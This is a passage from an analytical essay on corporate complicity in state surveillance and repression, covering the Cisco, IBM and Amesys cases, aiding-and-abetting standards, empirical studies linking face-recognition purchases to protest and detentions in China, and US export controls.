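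The case of Thermo Fisher, an American laboratory supplier, is more ambiguous. Until AP contacted the company in August 2025, its website marketed DNA kits to Chinese police as "designed" for the Chinese population, including Uyghurs and Tibetans. Forensic kits compare points at which people's DNA differs, and their makers choose points that vary a great deal within the population concerned. A kit that works well for Uyghurs will therefore help a detective in Urumqi solve a rape, but it will also help officials build a register of Uyghurs. Designing a kit for an ethnic group is thus different from designing it to repress that group, though an advertisement aimed at police in Xinjiang blurs the distinction.

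Sales material is better evidence about the seller than about the goods. A hard drive advertised as "tailor made" may be the ordinary drive in different packaging. But the advertisement, like IBM's 2009 pamphlet on the Urumqi riots, shows that the seller had thought about the product's use.

### Cisco and the first phase of the Golden Shield

Chinese officials began planning the Golden Shield soon after the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Within ten years they had a new target in Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that had spread quickly across China. The Communist Party banned its organisations in 1999 and began a campaign of detention, torture and forced renunciation.

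The fullest account of the alleged role of Cisco, the American network equipment maker, in this campaign comes from people who suffered in it. According to Oyez's case summary, *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I*, thirteen Chinese nationals and one US citizen, Charles Lee, sued the company. Justice Sonia Sotomayor set out their allegations in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). The plaintiffs alleged that Chinese engineers lacked the skills to build a system for tracking Falun Gong online, so officials invited American companies to propose one. They also alleged that Cisco's senior executives met China's president and supported the campaign's goals, that internal Cisco files called Falun Gong members "viruses", echoing Party propaganda, and that the Party chose Cisco to submit designs in 2001.

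According to the complaint, engineers in San Jose, California, then built a system that analysed patterns of Falun Gong activity on the internet to identify individual users, and monitored their traffic in real time. They continued to support and upgrade it, and later added video surveillance to find members at protests or religious practice. Interrogators used the stored information about prisoners' relatives to threaten the prisoners into renouncing their beliefs.

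If this is accurate, Cisco did much more than sell routers, the machines that pass internet traffic between networks. A standard router can block addresses or keywords that its owner enters, and companies use this to keep staff off gambling sites. But to write software that recognises the online habits of one religious group, somebody must first study that group.

Cisco disputes the allegations and told AP that the case could invite lawsuits over "legal exports of off-the-shelf goods and services". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief for Cisco, likewise says the company's sales of networking hardware and software were lawful and that the Commerce Department's rules permitted them. Cisco's general counsel told a Senate subcommittee in 2008 that the company sold the same equipment everywhere and did not customise it to help governments censor.

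The leaked sales material bears on this defence less directly than its critics suggest. Documents that reached the press in 2008 showed that Cisco regarded the Golden Shield as a sales opportunity, and quoted a Chinese official calling Falun Gong an "evil cult". Quoting a customer's aims does not prove that the seller shares them. A second presentation from the same year, which Kang's team reviewed, is more damaging because in it the company itself advertised that its products could identify over 90 percent of Falun Gong material on the web. A standard filter with a good list of keywords might achieve that, however, so the presentation is only weak evidence that Cisco's engineers built anything special, though it is strong evidence that some of its staff knew of the use.

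### IBM, Huadi and the 2009 blueprints

IBM worked on the second phase of the Golden Shield with Huadi, a state-owned subsidiary of China's biggest missile contractor. A whistleblower took thousands of pages of classified government blueprints out of China. According to Kang, they show that in 2009 the two companies worked on a counter-terrorism system for the Chinese military and the Ministry of State Security, and on the national fingerprint database. Huadi's blueprint listed "Consolidate Communist Party rule" as an aim and provided for databases to track hundreds of thousands of people online.

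These documents come from the project itself, whereas the detailed account of Cisco's work comes mostly from a complaint by the company's opponents. The project had both legitimate and repressive uses. A national fingerprint database identifies burglars as well as petitioners, and in 2015 the police used Golden Shield technology to identify human rights lawyers, then arrested hundreds of them.

The blueprints are weaker evidence of IBM's own role. They are plans, and Huadi, a Chinese contractor, wrote them for a Chinese state customer, so the political language was probably Huadi's. AP does not report how the two companies divided the design work. IBM might have drafted the tracking databases or only specified the servers they would run on.

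IBM said it had never sold any "fingerprinting-specific product or technology" to the Chinese government "in violation of US law". This denial does not cover general-purpose databases or lawful sales, so it is compatible with IBM having helped to build the system. The company suspended business with Huadi in 2019, ten years after the blueprints.

### IBM's punched cards in Nazi Germany

Historians have had far longer to study IBM's earlier work for a repressive state, and they have the archives. In the 1930s, offices processed large files with Hollerith machines, named after the American engineer who built them for the 1890 census. A clerk recorded each person's details as holes in a card, with separate columns for details such as religion and occupation. A sorting machine then dropped the cards into bins according to the hole in a chosen column. To find the Jewish doctors in a city, an operator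 sorted the city's cards by religion, then sorted the Jewish residents' cards by occupation.

IBM owned most of Dehomag, the German company that supplied Hollerith punch-card machines, from the early 1920s. Dehomag processed the 1933 census of Prussia, which covered about 41 million people and recorded religion. The 1939 census asked about Jewish grandparents on a separate form. Concentration camp offices used Hollerith cards to assign prisoners to forced labour. IBM's president, Thomas Watson, accepted a medal from Hitler's government in 1937 and returned it in 1940.

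Dehomag leased its machines to customers, serviced them and supplied the cards. The columns on a card had no fixed meaning, so someone had to lay out the cards for each job. Each application of the standard machine was therefore customised, and Dehomag kept working with the customer long after delivery.

The journalist Edwin Black argued in *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001) that IBM in New York knowingly provided the means to identify and deport Europe's Jews. Historians have disputed how much the killing depended on IBM's machines. Michael Thad Allen, a historian of the SS, argued in a 2002 review that Black greatly exaggerated their importance. Much of the information behind deportation lists came from local police registers and from lists that the Nazis forced Jewish communities to compile, and clerks could search these by hand. Historians have also disputed what IBM in New York knew and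 controlled, especially after the United States entered the war and a German custodian took charge of its subsidiary Dehomag. IBM has said that the Nazi authorities controlled the subsidiary before and during the war, and that the company has few records from the period.

No court settled either point. Survivors who sued IBM in the United States in 2001 withdrew the case to avoid delaying a German compensation fund. A Romani organisation sued in Geneva, and the Swiss courts dismissed the claim in 2006 because it came too late.

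### Knowing about a crime and intending it

In law, an aider and abettor is someone who helps another person commit a wrong. The help must usually have made a substantial difference. Courts disagree about what the helper must have known or intended.

A shopkeeper who sells a crowbar to a man he knows is about to burgle a house wants only the money from the sale, while a lookout who will share the loot wants the burglary to happen. A knowledge standard makes both of them accomplices, but a purpose standard covers only the lookout. Companies that supply a police force are nearly always like the shopkeeper, because they want the sale and do not care much who goes to prison. The choice of standard therefore decides most cases brought against them before a court examines the facts.

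The best-known precedent for the knowledge standard concerned an ordinary product. Bruno Tesch's firm in Hamburg sold Zyklon B, a pesticide for fumigating ships and clothing, and supplied it to concentration camps. In 1946 a British military court found that Tesch and his deputy knew the SS was killing people with it, and both were hanged. The court acquitted a technician at the firm. The prosecution did not have to prove that Tesch wanted anyone to die. The statute of the International Criminal Court, however, requires an aider to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime.

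A second difficulty is what the supplier must know. A company may know only that police will use its system, or also that they will use it to find members of a banned religion, or also that they will torture the members they find. Each goes further than the last, and a company may have good evidence of the first but only newspaper reports of the third.

### The apartheid cases against IBM

South Africans raised these questions in court against IBM before the Falun Gong plaintiffs did. Starting in 2002, they sued many multinational companies in New York under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in American federal courts. They alleged that IBM had supplied computer systems that the apartheid government used to register people by race, and had helped the government strip black South Africans of their citizenship by assigning them to nominally independent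 "homelands".

In 2009 Judge Shira Scheindlin made the same distinction the companies had made. She ruled that selling ordinary cars and trucks to the government was not enough to support a claim, because nothing about them connected the sale to a crime. She let the claims about military vehicles and identity systems continue. But in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled, in a different case, that the 1789 law does not reach wrongs committed abroad. This badly damaged the South Africans' case, because local subsidiaries had done most of the business.

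The most specific allegation against IBM, and the one that remained, was that the company itself had designed hardware and software in the United States to produce identity documents for one homeland, Bophuthatswana. In 2015 a federal appeals court accepted that this conduct was connected closely enough to the United States for the claim to be considered. It still ruled for IBM, because knowing of the consequences was not enough for liability and the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that IBM's purpose was to deprive anyone of citizenship. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016.

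The plaintiffs alleged that the supplier had customised its product for a racial policy, and they still lost. Under a purpose standard, customisation shows only that the supplier wanted to satisfy the customer.

### Doe v. Cisco, from 2011 to 2026

The Falun Gong plaintiffs sued Cisco and two of its executives in California in 2011. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute and, in Lee's case, on the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows a victim to sue a person who "subjects" the victim to torture. Neither law mentions aiding and abetting.

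District judge Edward Davila dismissed the case in 2014, finding its connection with the United States too weak. He also reasoned that the system, even as Cisco had allegedly customised it, had many uses in ordinary crime control that did not involve torture, and that the plaintiffs had not shown that Cisco knew torture would follow an arrest. He thus accepted the dual-use argument for a product that the plaintiffs said Cisco had built for the persecution.

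The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived the main claims against Cisco in 2023. The majority held that international law clearly recognises aiding and abetting, and that knowledge is enough. Judge Morgan Christen dissented in part, pointing out that no court could find Cisco liable without first finding that the Chinese Communist Party and the Ministry of Public Security had broken international law, which could harm relations with China. In 2024 the court declined to rehear the case, with six judges dissenting.

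The Supreme Court asked for the US government's opinion in May 2025 and agreed to take the case in January 2026, according to *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, a page by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supported Cisco. The government also supported Cisco. The justices ruled for the company on 23 June 2026, by six votes to three on the Alien Tort Statute. Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the majority that the torture law does not cover aiding and abetting, so only Sotomayor dissented on that question, according to White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*.

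Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion depended on who may create a right to sue. The Alien Tort Statute gives courts power to hear a type of case but does not itself give anyone a claim. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Court had nevertheless left room for judges to recognise a few new claims. The plaintiff had to show a rule of international law with definite content and wide acceptance, and the judges had to consider it prudent to act without Congress.

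Barrett argued that nobody can now meet the second condition. Under later decisions, a court must stop if there is a single good reason to leave the matter to Congress, and there always is one in suits about foreign atrocities, because they affect foreign relations. Congress had also passed a narrower remedy in the 1991 law. The Court therefore ruled that judges may not create any new claims under the statute. It left in place three that lawyers already recognised in the eighteenth century, which concern piracy, ambassadors and safe conducts. Because the statute gave the plaintiffs no claim for the persecution itself, they had no claim under it for helping with the persecution.

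In dissent, Sotomayor accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. She noted that Cisco had not contested that international law prohibits these abuses and helping with them. She thought judges should weigh the diplomatic risk case by case, and found it small here. American presidents and Congress had condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong for years, the defendant was an American company, and China had not filed an objection, though it had in an earlier case. Her argument about diplomatic risk seems stronger than the majority's, but it does not answer the majority's claim that Congress should decide such things. The two sides mainly disagreed about the powers of judges.

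The Court assumed, as courts do on a motion to dismiss, that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and ruled that the law would still offer no remedy. It did not decide whether Cisco helped the persecution or customised anything. In fifteen years, no trial court heard a witness or weighed Cisco's evidence against the plaintiffs'.

Other defendants quickly tried to use the ruling. In July 2026 CACI (2026), a military contractor, asked a federal appeals court to throw out a judgment over the abuse of detainees in Iraq, arguing that the Cisco decision had removed the courts' power to hear the case. White & Case also expects out-of-court settlements to shrink. A lawsuit that survives the early stages can force a company to hand over evidence, including its contracts, emails and design documents, but American courts will now seldom order this in cases about repression abroad unless Congress changes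 the law.

### French criminal cases over Libya and Egypt

French cases against suppliers have gone through criminal law. Amesys, a French technology company, sold Muammar Gaddafi's government a system called Eagle that could intercept internet traffic across Libya. After the regime fell in 2011, journalists found a monitoring centre with the company's name on the wall, and human rights groups filed a complaint that year. Investigating judges later took up a second complaint, about a successor company, Nexa, and the sale of a similar system to Egypt.

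In June 2021 the judges charged four executives of Amesys and Nexa with complicity in torture and, in the Egyptian case, enforced disappearance as well. The companies have denied wrongdoing, and Amesys said it signed its contract when Western governments were restoring relations with Libya and wanted the country's help against terrorism. Late in 2022 a Paris appeals court upheld the charges over Libya but cancelled those against Nexa and its managers. By then the Libyan investigation had lasted about ten years without a trial.

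France's highest court has adopted the knowledge standard. In 2021, in a case about the cement maker Lafarge's payments to the Islamic State group in Syria, it ruled that an accomplice to crimes against humanity need not share the perpetrators' aims. The accomplice need only know that they are committing or about to commit such crimes and give help that makes the crimes easier. A supplier interested only in money can therefore be convicted. The Eagle case is also factually simpler than Cisco's, because a system that intercepts a whole country's traffic has a narrower range of customers than a router. Prosecutors must still connect the system to particular people whom the Libyan security services tortured.

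### Does the line between standard and customised hold?

The distinction between standard and custom technology holds at the extremes. Nvidia did not tailor a GPU to the detention of Uyghurs by manufacturing it, while a program that detects Falun Gong members by their browsing habits has no other use. Between these extremes, large police systems combine standard parts with custom work, so both sides of a dispute can usually describe the same sale truthfully. Cisco's routers may well have been off the shelf even if its engineers designed the network to target Falun Gong. The custom work consists of design, configuration, training and support, so an inspector who examined only the equipment would miss it. Contracts and emails would show it, but outsiders rarely see them without a leak or a court order.

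The supplier need not do the customising itself. Landasoft adapted i2, Sugon assembled the Urumqi computers and Huadi wrote blueprints with IBM. A rule that punished only customisation would encourage large firms to sell components, leave the customising to a local partner and avoid asking what the partner was building.

Customisation has proved neither necessary nor sufficient for legal liability. Tesch was hanged for selling an ordinary pesticide, while IBM won a case in which plaintiffs alleged it had designed identity documents for a racial policy. Customisation is more useful as evidence of what a supplier knew. Engineers have to be told whom to track before they can design a tracking system for a religious movement, whereas a company can sell a router without learning much about the buyer.

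Refusing custom work for repression would harm legitimate users least. If Nvidia stopped selling GPUs in China, hospitals and universities there would lose them along with the police, but if a network company declined to write software for detecting one religion, hospitals and fraud investigators would lose nothing. Such refusals are therefore the cleanest way for a supplier to separate legitimate uses from repression, and the supplier needs to know nothing about the final buyer beyond the buyer's own specification.

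The effect of such a refusal depends on who else can do the work. The Falun Gong plaintiffs allege that Chinese engineers could not have built the system in 2001. If so, American companies could have delayed it by refusing. By 2025, according to Kang, Chinese companies had built on the American technology and in some cases replaced it, so an American firm that turned down the same job would mostly be sending it to a Chinese competitor.

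## Statistical studies of surveillance technology and repression

Comparing places that acquired surveillance technology at different times or in different amounts can help researchers estimate what police would have done without it, which leaks and lawsuits cannot show. China suits this work because it has about 3,000 counties under one ruling party, and their police did not all receive the same equipment in the same year. Researchers still have to separate the effect of the equipment from the effect of the unrest that led police to buy it.

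### Protest and police purchases of face recognition

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether face recognition helps the Chinese state control protest and whether that use in turn helps the industry. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted by computer from news reports. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats to boycott. From a government database of nearly three million contracts, they picked out those with 7,837 Chinese firms that make face recognition. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of these contracts. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

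They then compared unrest in each prefecture (the level of government above the county) with what its police bought in the next quarter. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation, or 18 events, preceded an increase in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 of a contract, against an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest and most in the quarter after it. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

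An economic slump could cause both protests and a change in police budgets, so the economists isolated the part of unrest that weather could predict. If people are protesting in several cities on the same day and a thunderstorm breaks over one of them, the storm affects how many people go out there but has no obvious effect on what the police buy three months later. An algorithm chose the best predictors from 18 weather measures, combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, and the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. However, the algorithm divides the data at random, and the published figure comes from one such division. Across a hundred divisions the median was 0.24, which is a safer number to quote.

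Police buy face recognition where they expect more protests, so the economists could not measure its effect by counting protests after a purchase. Instead, they tested whether weather that usually brings protesters out did so less where the police already had more face recognition. Where the police had an average stock of contracts, one standard deviation of favourable weather raised unrest by an estimated 0.92 standard deviations. A stock one standard deviation larger reduced that effect by 0.23, or a quarter. Where police had accumulated both face recognition and cameras, the reduction was more than half.

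Face recognition bought by public hospitals, schools and banks did not clearly reduce unrest, so the result probably does not come from these places having more modern governments. Cameras without face recognition did not reduce unrest either.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In two of the four versions of the main test, the result barely reached the weakest conventional level of statistical significance. The test also measures how strongly unrest responds to weather, not the total amount of unrest. In ordinary weather, prefectures with more cameras and face recognition recorded somewhat more unrest, perhaps because they had bought the equipment in response to unrest. The events come from news reports, so the result would look the same whether police prevented protests or got better at keeping them out of the news. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's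 stability rests mainly on AI.

In theory, surveillance could also increase protest. In the model in Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent*, surveillance frightens people because they expect a better-informed government to repress more. But it also gives them an occasion to coordinate, and can stimulate dissent when they have access to public information. In the Chinese data, the deterrent effect seems larger, at least for the kinds of protest that newspapers report.

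### How police data improves civilian products

The same economists also tracked the firms that sold to the police. They classified a contract as politically motivated if a security agency signed it in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter, but they did not observe the motive itself. In the two years after its first such contract, a firm registered about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About five of the ten were for commercial customers and three or four for government.

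Winning any government contract might help a firm, so the economists also compared the police suppliers with firms that had signed contracts with hospitals, schools or similar bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. The police suppliers still produced about ten more products, five or six of them commercial. After adjustment for firm size and contract value, the gap fell to four products, two of them commercial, and neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. The economists object that this adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure, since a large contract is one way that police business helps a firm. That objection is reasonable, but the money from the contracts may still explain much of the result.

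These figures also depend on a computer model that sorted the products by intended customer and was right about 72 percent of the time, so some software counted as "commercial" may be for government. The paper acknowledges that the products counted are mostly modest improvements, not breakthroughs.

To separate the effect of data from the effect of money, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, compared police suppliers with one another. They start from a simple model of a firm that writes software for both the state and private customers:

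- commercial software = *F*(government data, private data, shared tools, staff on commercial work)
- government software = *G*(government data, private data, shared tools, staff on government work)

A police contract can raise or lower a firm's commercial output, depending on whether the gain from data outweighs the loss of engineers' time. Engineers working on a police system cannot work on a system for shops at the same time, but the firm can use the same street video to train both.

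Firms with contracts from police in prefectures with an above-median number of high-resolution cameras presumably gained access to more footage. Over three years, they produced about two more commercial products than firms whose police customers had fewer cameras. Both groups had the money, reputation and connections that come with police work, so those benefits are less likely to explain the difference. The main weakness is that the economists counted cameras but did not observe what footage any firm received or how it used it.

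In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang offered an explanation that he called speculation: "the same algorithm can be applied in multiple places at the same time."

In Xinjiang, a product built for ordinary investigations ended up in a system of mass detention. Separation also fails in a second way, when civilian products benefit from police work. A shop that buys face recognition to spot shoplifters may be using an algorithm trained on police video of people who had no chance to refuse. A rule against selling to repressive police would not prevent this, because the shop is a legitimate customer. A firm that turns down police work also loses the data as well as the fee, and its civilian product may then fall behind a competitor's.

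Beraja and colleagues found that police contracts signed after unrest led to at least as much commercial software as contracts signed in calm periods. The calm-period contracts are the better guide to the mechanism, because ordinary policing also supplies video for improving the software. Repression matters because it makes the police buy more, not because it improves the software itself.

The gains also do not show that surveillance is good for innovation as a whole, because the firms in these studies all make face recognition and the results would miss a loss in another field. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman's *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (2021), the earlier version of the data paper, includes a model in which a surveillance state's purchases may speed up growth but also distort research, draw resources away from other work and infringe civil liberties. *Artificial Intelligence,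 Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) points out that censorship and surveillance produce data for AI but can also hinder researchers.

### The Golden Shield, arrests and welfare

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), the political scientist Xu Xu studied how the Golden Shield affected arrests and welfare spending. Xu argues that because people who hate the government hide it, no dictator can tell determined opponents from people who are only dissatisfied. One response is to spend on things everybody likes, such as clinics and pensions, so that the merely dissatisfied do not protest. If surveillance identifies the determined opponents, the government can arrest them, which is cheaper, and spend less on everybody else. Xu therefore expected arrests to rise and welfare spending to fall.

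The method compares changes in counties with and without a new surveillance system. Suppose police spending rises from 100 to 120 in a county with the system and from 90 to 105 in a county without it. The system's estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, which is 5. This estimate is valid only if spending in both counties would have changed by the same amount without the system.

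In the first phase, police built population databases, tracked identity cards in hotels and stations, and installed tools for monitoring the internet. The Ministry of Public Security praised about 40 prefectures for finishing it by 2005, and Xu treated the other 280 or so as unfinished. Counties in the praised prefectures then increased spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 11.6 percent more than the rest. A second model, which allows for counties with high past spending getting the system sooner, put the difference at 3.6 percent. Xu treats these as the upper and lower limits of the true effect.

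The second phase added street cameras and reached 660 pilot counties in three waves, which finished in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Xu used 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017 from a US congressional commission's database of political prisoners. Pilot counties detained about 0.1 more people a year than other counties, against an average of 0.13. The increase remained when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where arrests are most common, though in one of the two models it was only half as large.

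Counties that had finished the first phase of the system spent about 29 million yuan more on security than other counties, 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture. Education spending did not clearly change. These figures are differences in growth, and most counties with the system still increased welfare spending, but by less than other counties. Because the combined shortfall in welfare and agriculture was larger than the extra spending on security, Xu argues that the police were not simply using up the welfare budget.

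The welfare result is weaker than the one on arrests. The calculation uses amounts in yuan, so rich counties count for more, and the spending data stop in 2007, two years after the first phase ended. For the second phase, Xu used measures such as hospital beds, which fell by 2.4 percent relative to other counties, and harvests, with cotton down 12 percent. Xu uses harvests as a proxy for local government support to farmers, but a county that is turning into a city will also grow less cotton. Xu adjusts for industrial output, which should remove some, but maybe not all, of this effect.

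By 2017 police in pilot counties were arresting about as many people as police in other counties. Xu suggests that police may already have detained most of the dissidents they could find, or that people had learned to hide, but the data cannot show which. The count also omits most of what happened in Xinjiang, where the IJOP was flagging thousands of people a week. The study therefore covers the routine arrest of activists and petitioners but not mass detention.

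### Internet access and killing in Syria

Anita Gohdes, a political scientist, studied the same problem of information in a much more violent setting, the Syrian civil war. The Syrian government controlled the country's internet connections and could cut off a region or the whole country. It also used the network to spy on people, so when it shut the network off, it lost information as well as denying it to opponents.

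Gohdes collected more than 60,000 records of killings by the government. She used a text-classifying program to separate targeted killings, in which the government chose the victim, from untargeted ones. She then compared places and periods with more and less internet access. More access was associated with more targeted killing. Where the government restricted the internet or shut it down, its violence was more indiscriminate, according to *The connection between internet accessibility and state violence*, an account by the Hertie School, the Berlin university where she worked. Shutdowns also coincided with more killing overall, especially where government forces were fighting opposition groups.

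These findings are about information in general, and Gohdes did not study any particular product. The main weakness is that one government decided both who had internet access and whom to kill. An army that is about to shell a town may first cut off its internet, in which case the missing connection does not cause the shelling. The records may also differ, because people who can still get online can report a neighbour's death in enough detail for the program to recognise a targeted killing, while a death during a shutdown may leave only a name and a date. *Repression in the Digital Age* (Gohdes 2024) extends the argument to Iran, where the network is also highly centralised.

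Xu's results and the Syrian findings together suggest that the effect of better information depends on what a government would do without it. A Chinese county in peacetime would largely have spent more on the public instead of arresting activists, so better surveillance made people worse off. The Syrian army's alternative in wartime was violence against whole districts. Taking surveillance away from such an army might not save lives, but that is not a reason to supply an army with it.

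### Which governments import face recognition

Beraja, Kao and colleagues followed their protest study with *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), which examines sales abroad. It uses data on 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, starting from a list by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and adding company announcements and news reports. The main analysis covers the 100 largest economies and classifies each as a mature democracy or as a weak democracy or autocracy. The table gives the average number of deals per importing country.

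| Deals per importing country | 48 mature democracies | 52 weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Democracies buy more surveillance AI, partly because they are richer. But compared with its exports of other advanced goods, such as robots, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such difference. Chinese foreign aid did not explain the pattern in China's exports.

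Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more face recognition AI from China in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a deal that year rose by about 7 to 10 percentage points, a result barely distinguishable from zero. There was no such increase in mature democracies or in purchases of American AI. The autocracies and weak democracies also imported more Chinese weapons when unrest rose, which suggests that they were buying face recognition as part of a crackdown.

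The quality of elections later fell in countries that imported Chinese AI during unrest. One of the 21 countries that bought more than the median amount in those years became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the imports caused the decline, and they think both may result from a government's decision to tighten control. They found a similar, less certain decline when autocracies bought American AI during unrest, so the seller's nationality may matter less than the buyer's plans.

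Press announcements are an imperfect record of trade, and contracts with secret police are the most likely to be missing. The economists knew the value of only about 5 percent of deals, and some buyers were private companies. Their measure of unrest is also broad. It includes coercion and investigations, and one sample headline is about Laotian police arresting activists who were planning protests. Some of the measured link between unrest and imports may therefore be a link between crackdowns and imports.

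Three of the 23 American companies in the study's data had publicly restricted such sales. IBM banned exports by type of regime, Microsoft stopped selling to police departments and Google stopped selling to governments. The earliest ban dates from 2018, so the economists repeated the analysis with deals from before that year. They found much the same pattern in Chinese sales, while American sales leaned even further towards mature democracies. The bans therefore do not explain why autocracies buy from China.

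### Whether a determined state would repress anyway

The Chinese studies found that pilot counties detained more people than their neighbours, and that protest became less responsive to favourable conditions where the police had bought face recognition. These findings count against the strongest version of an argument that suppliers' defenders often make, that any one tool makes little difference because a government set on repression will find a way. Every county answers to the same party, and its leaders' careers depend on preventing unrest, so if tools made no difference, pilot counties should have gone on detaining people at the same rate as their neighbours.

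The effects are moderate, though. An extra 0.1 detentions a year in each of 660 pilot counties adds up to roughly 60 more recorded political prisoners a year nationwide. This is an undercount, because the database includes only cases that outsiders heard about. Officials in Xinjiang detained far more people because they had political targets to meet. Differences in equipment between Chinese counties cannot explain those detentions, which gives the defenders' argument some support.

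The studies provide much less evidence about imported tools. Xu compared counties with and without a system, regardless of who had made the parts. If American companies could have delayed the early Golden Shield by refusing to supply it, as the Falun Gong plaintiffs' allegations imply, they might also have delayed some of the effects that Xu measured. But the face recognition contracts went to Chinese firms, so foreign companies had little to refuse.

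Imports should matter most to governments that cannot build surveillance systems themselves. Many of the autocracies in the export study cannot build them, but they could buy from China when American firms declined to sell. The data contain no group of countries that every major supplier refused to supply, so nobody can yet say how much repression a complete refusal would prevent.

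## Export rules and what they have stopped

A government can forbid all its companies to make a sale and press its allies to do the same, whereas a firm can refuse only its own sales. Governments do this through export controls, which require a company to get a licence before it sends listed goods, software or knowledge to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences for most dual-use products.

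### Items, end users and end uses

The simplest rules name a product. An American company needs a licence to send police handcuffs to any buyer in China, so it can follow the rule without knowing anything about the customer. General-purpose goods escape such rules because a description that covers the server in a police data centre also covers the same server in a hospital, and narrowing it to exclude the hospital's server would exclude the police's too. American law puts products that match no description into a residual class, which companies can send to most buyers without a licence.

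Other rules restrict sales to named buyers. The US Entity List identifies foreign organisations to which companies may not send items covered by American export rules without a licence. If a police bureau is on the list, a supplier normally needs a licence to sell it even general-purpose goods, such as a server or American pens. But officials have to know the buyer's name, and the buyer can get around the list by using a new name or a middleman.

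End-use rules restrict exports according to their purpose. Most companies can export an ordinary pump freely, but an American exporter who knows that the pump is for a chemical weapons plant needs a licence. These rules come closest to separating benign from harmful use, since they restrict only the harmful one, but they depend on what the exporter knows. Under American rules, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, and a company that deliberately avoids the facts cannot use its ignorance as a defence. A prosecutor still has to prove what the staff knew or avoided.

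In July 2020, BIS asked the public how it should control surveillance technology. Eleven of the 22 replies favoured rules on end users and end uses over longer lists of items, according to its later proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). Exporters argued that the products were widely available and had many uses, so a list would either cover too much or quickly go out of date. They had an interest in rules about buyers, which let them keep selling to other customers, but they were right about cameras, servers and databases.

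### The police-equipment ban after Tiananmen

After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, the United States stopped licensing exports of "crime control and detection" equipment to China. Congress wrote the ban into law in 1990. Burke, Kang and Tau (2025) found in an AP investigation, *The U.S. keeps warning about China's surveillance tech threat*, that the ban largely ended American exports of restraints, helmets, shields and batons to Chinese entities.

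The list hardly changed as policing changed. Regulators warned sex shops not to ship novelty gold handcuffs to China, while American firms could sell routers, servers, software and eventually AI surveillance systems to the Chinese police. The list covered fingerprint recognition systems, but companies could still sell equipment that processed, stored and compared fingerprints. A fingerprint scanner is easier to describe in a regulation than the computer behind it, which looks like any other computer.

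Members of Congress introduced bills to bring newer policing technology under the ban in 2006, 2007, 2009, 2011 and 2013, and all of them failed. The Commerce Department asked in 2008 whether it should add biometric devices and integrated security systems, but the administration's term ended before the department acted. Most of the department's attempts to tighten the controls in 2014 and 2015 also failed.

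During much of this period, other officials were helping American firms sell to China. Burke and her colleagues used archived web pages, records requests and interviews to show that five administrations, Republican and Democratic, had allowed or assisted sales to Chinese police, government agencies and surveillance companies. The department's export-promotion service invited American security firms to a Chinese exposition in 2004. In 2007 it offered a $35 webinar on selling to China's security market. In 2010, a year after the Urumqi riots, the US ambassador led a trade mission to Xinjiang. These records don't show how many contracts resulted.

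Two officials who ran export controls under President Obama told AP why they were reluctant to restrict exports. Eric Hirschhorn asked whether the United States should stop selling computers to China because one in 10,000 would hold data about a dissident. Kevin Wolf, who began drafting a rule on surveillance equipment in early 2016, said that 99 percent of the uses of such items were benign, and that a ban on cameras that can read a face would "blow up international trade". His colleagues thought the draft was too complicated, and it failed.

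Both men had a good argument against controlling computers or cameras regardless of the buyer, but it is much weaker as an argument for letting companies sell them to the police in Xinjiang, because a rule naming those police would have affected almost none of the benign trade.

### The Entity List action of October 2019

The United States adopted such a rule on 7 October 2019, when the Commerce Department announced that it was adding 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Twenty were police or other government bodies: the regional Public Security Bureau, 18 subordinate bureaus and one institute. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the AI firms SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek. Suppliers needed a licence to send them any American item, and BIS would by default refuse nearly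 all applications.

BIS had added 103 organisations to the Entity List on human rights grounds by July 2024, according to the Federal Register. One was Xinjiang Lianhai Chuangzhi, the CETC subsidiary named in procurement notices as the supplier of the IJOP. BIS added it in July 2021, more than four years after the mass referrals to the camps began.

A listing applies only to items that American rules cover. These include American goods wherever they are, but generally not foreign-made goods in which controlled American parts make up less than a quarter of the value. After the Chinese telecoms company Huawei was listed in May 2019, the American memory chip maker Micron worked out that some of its chips fell outside the rules and resumed selling them to Huawei within weeks.

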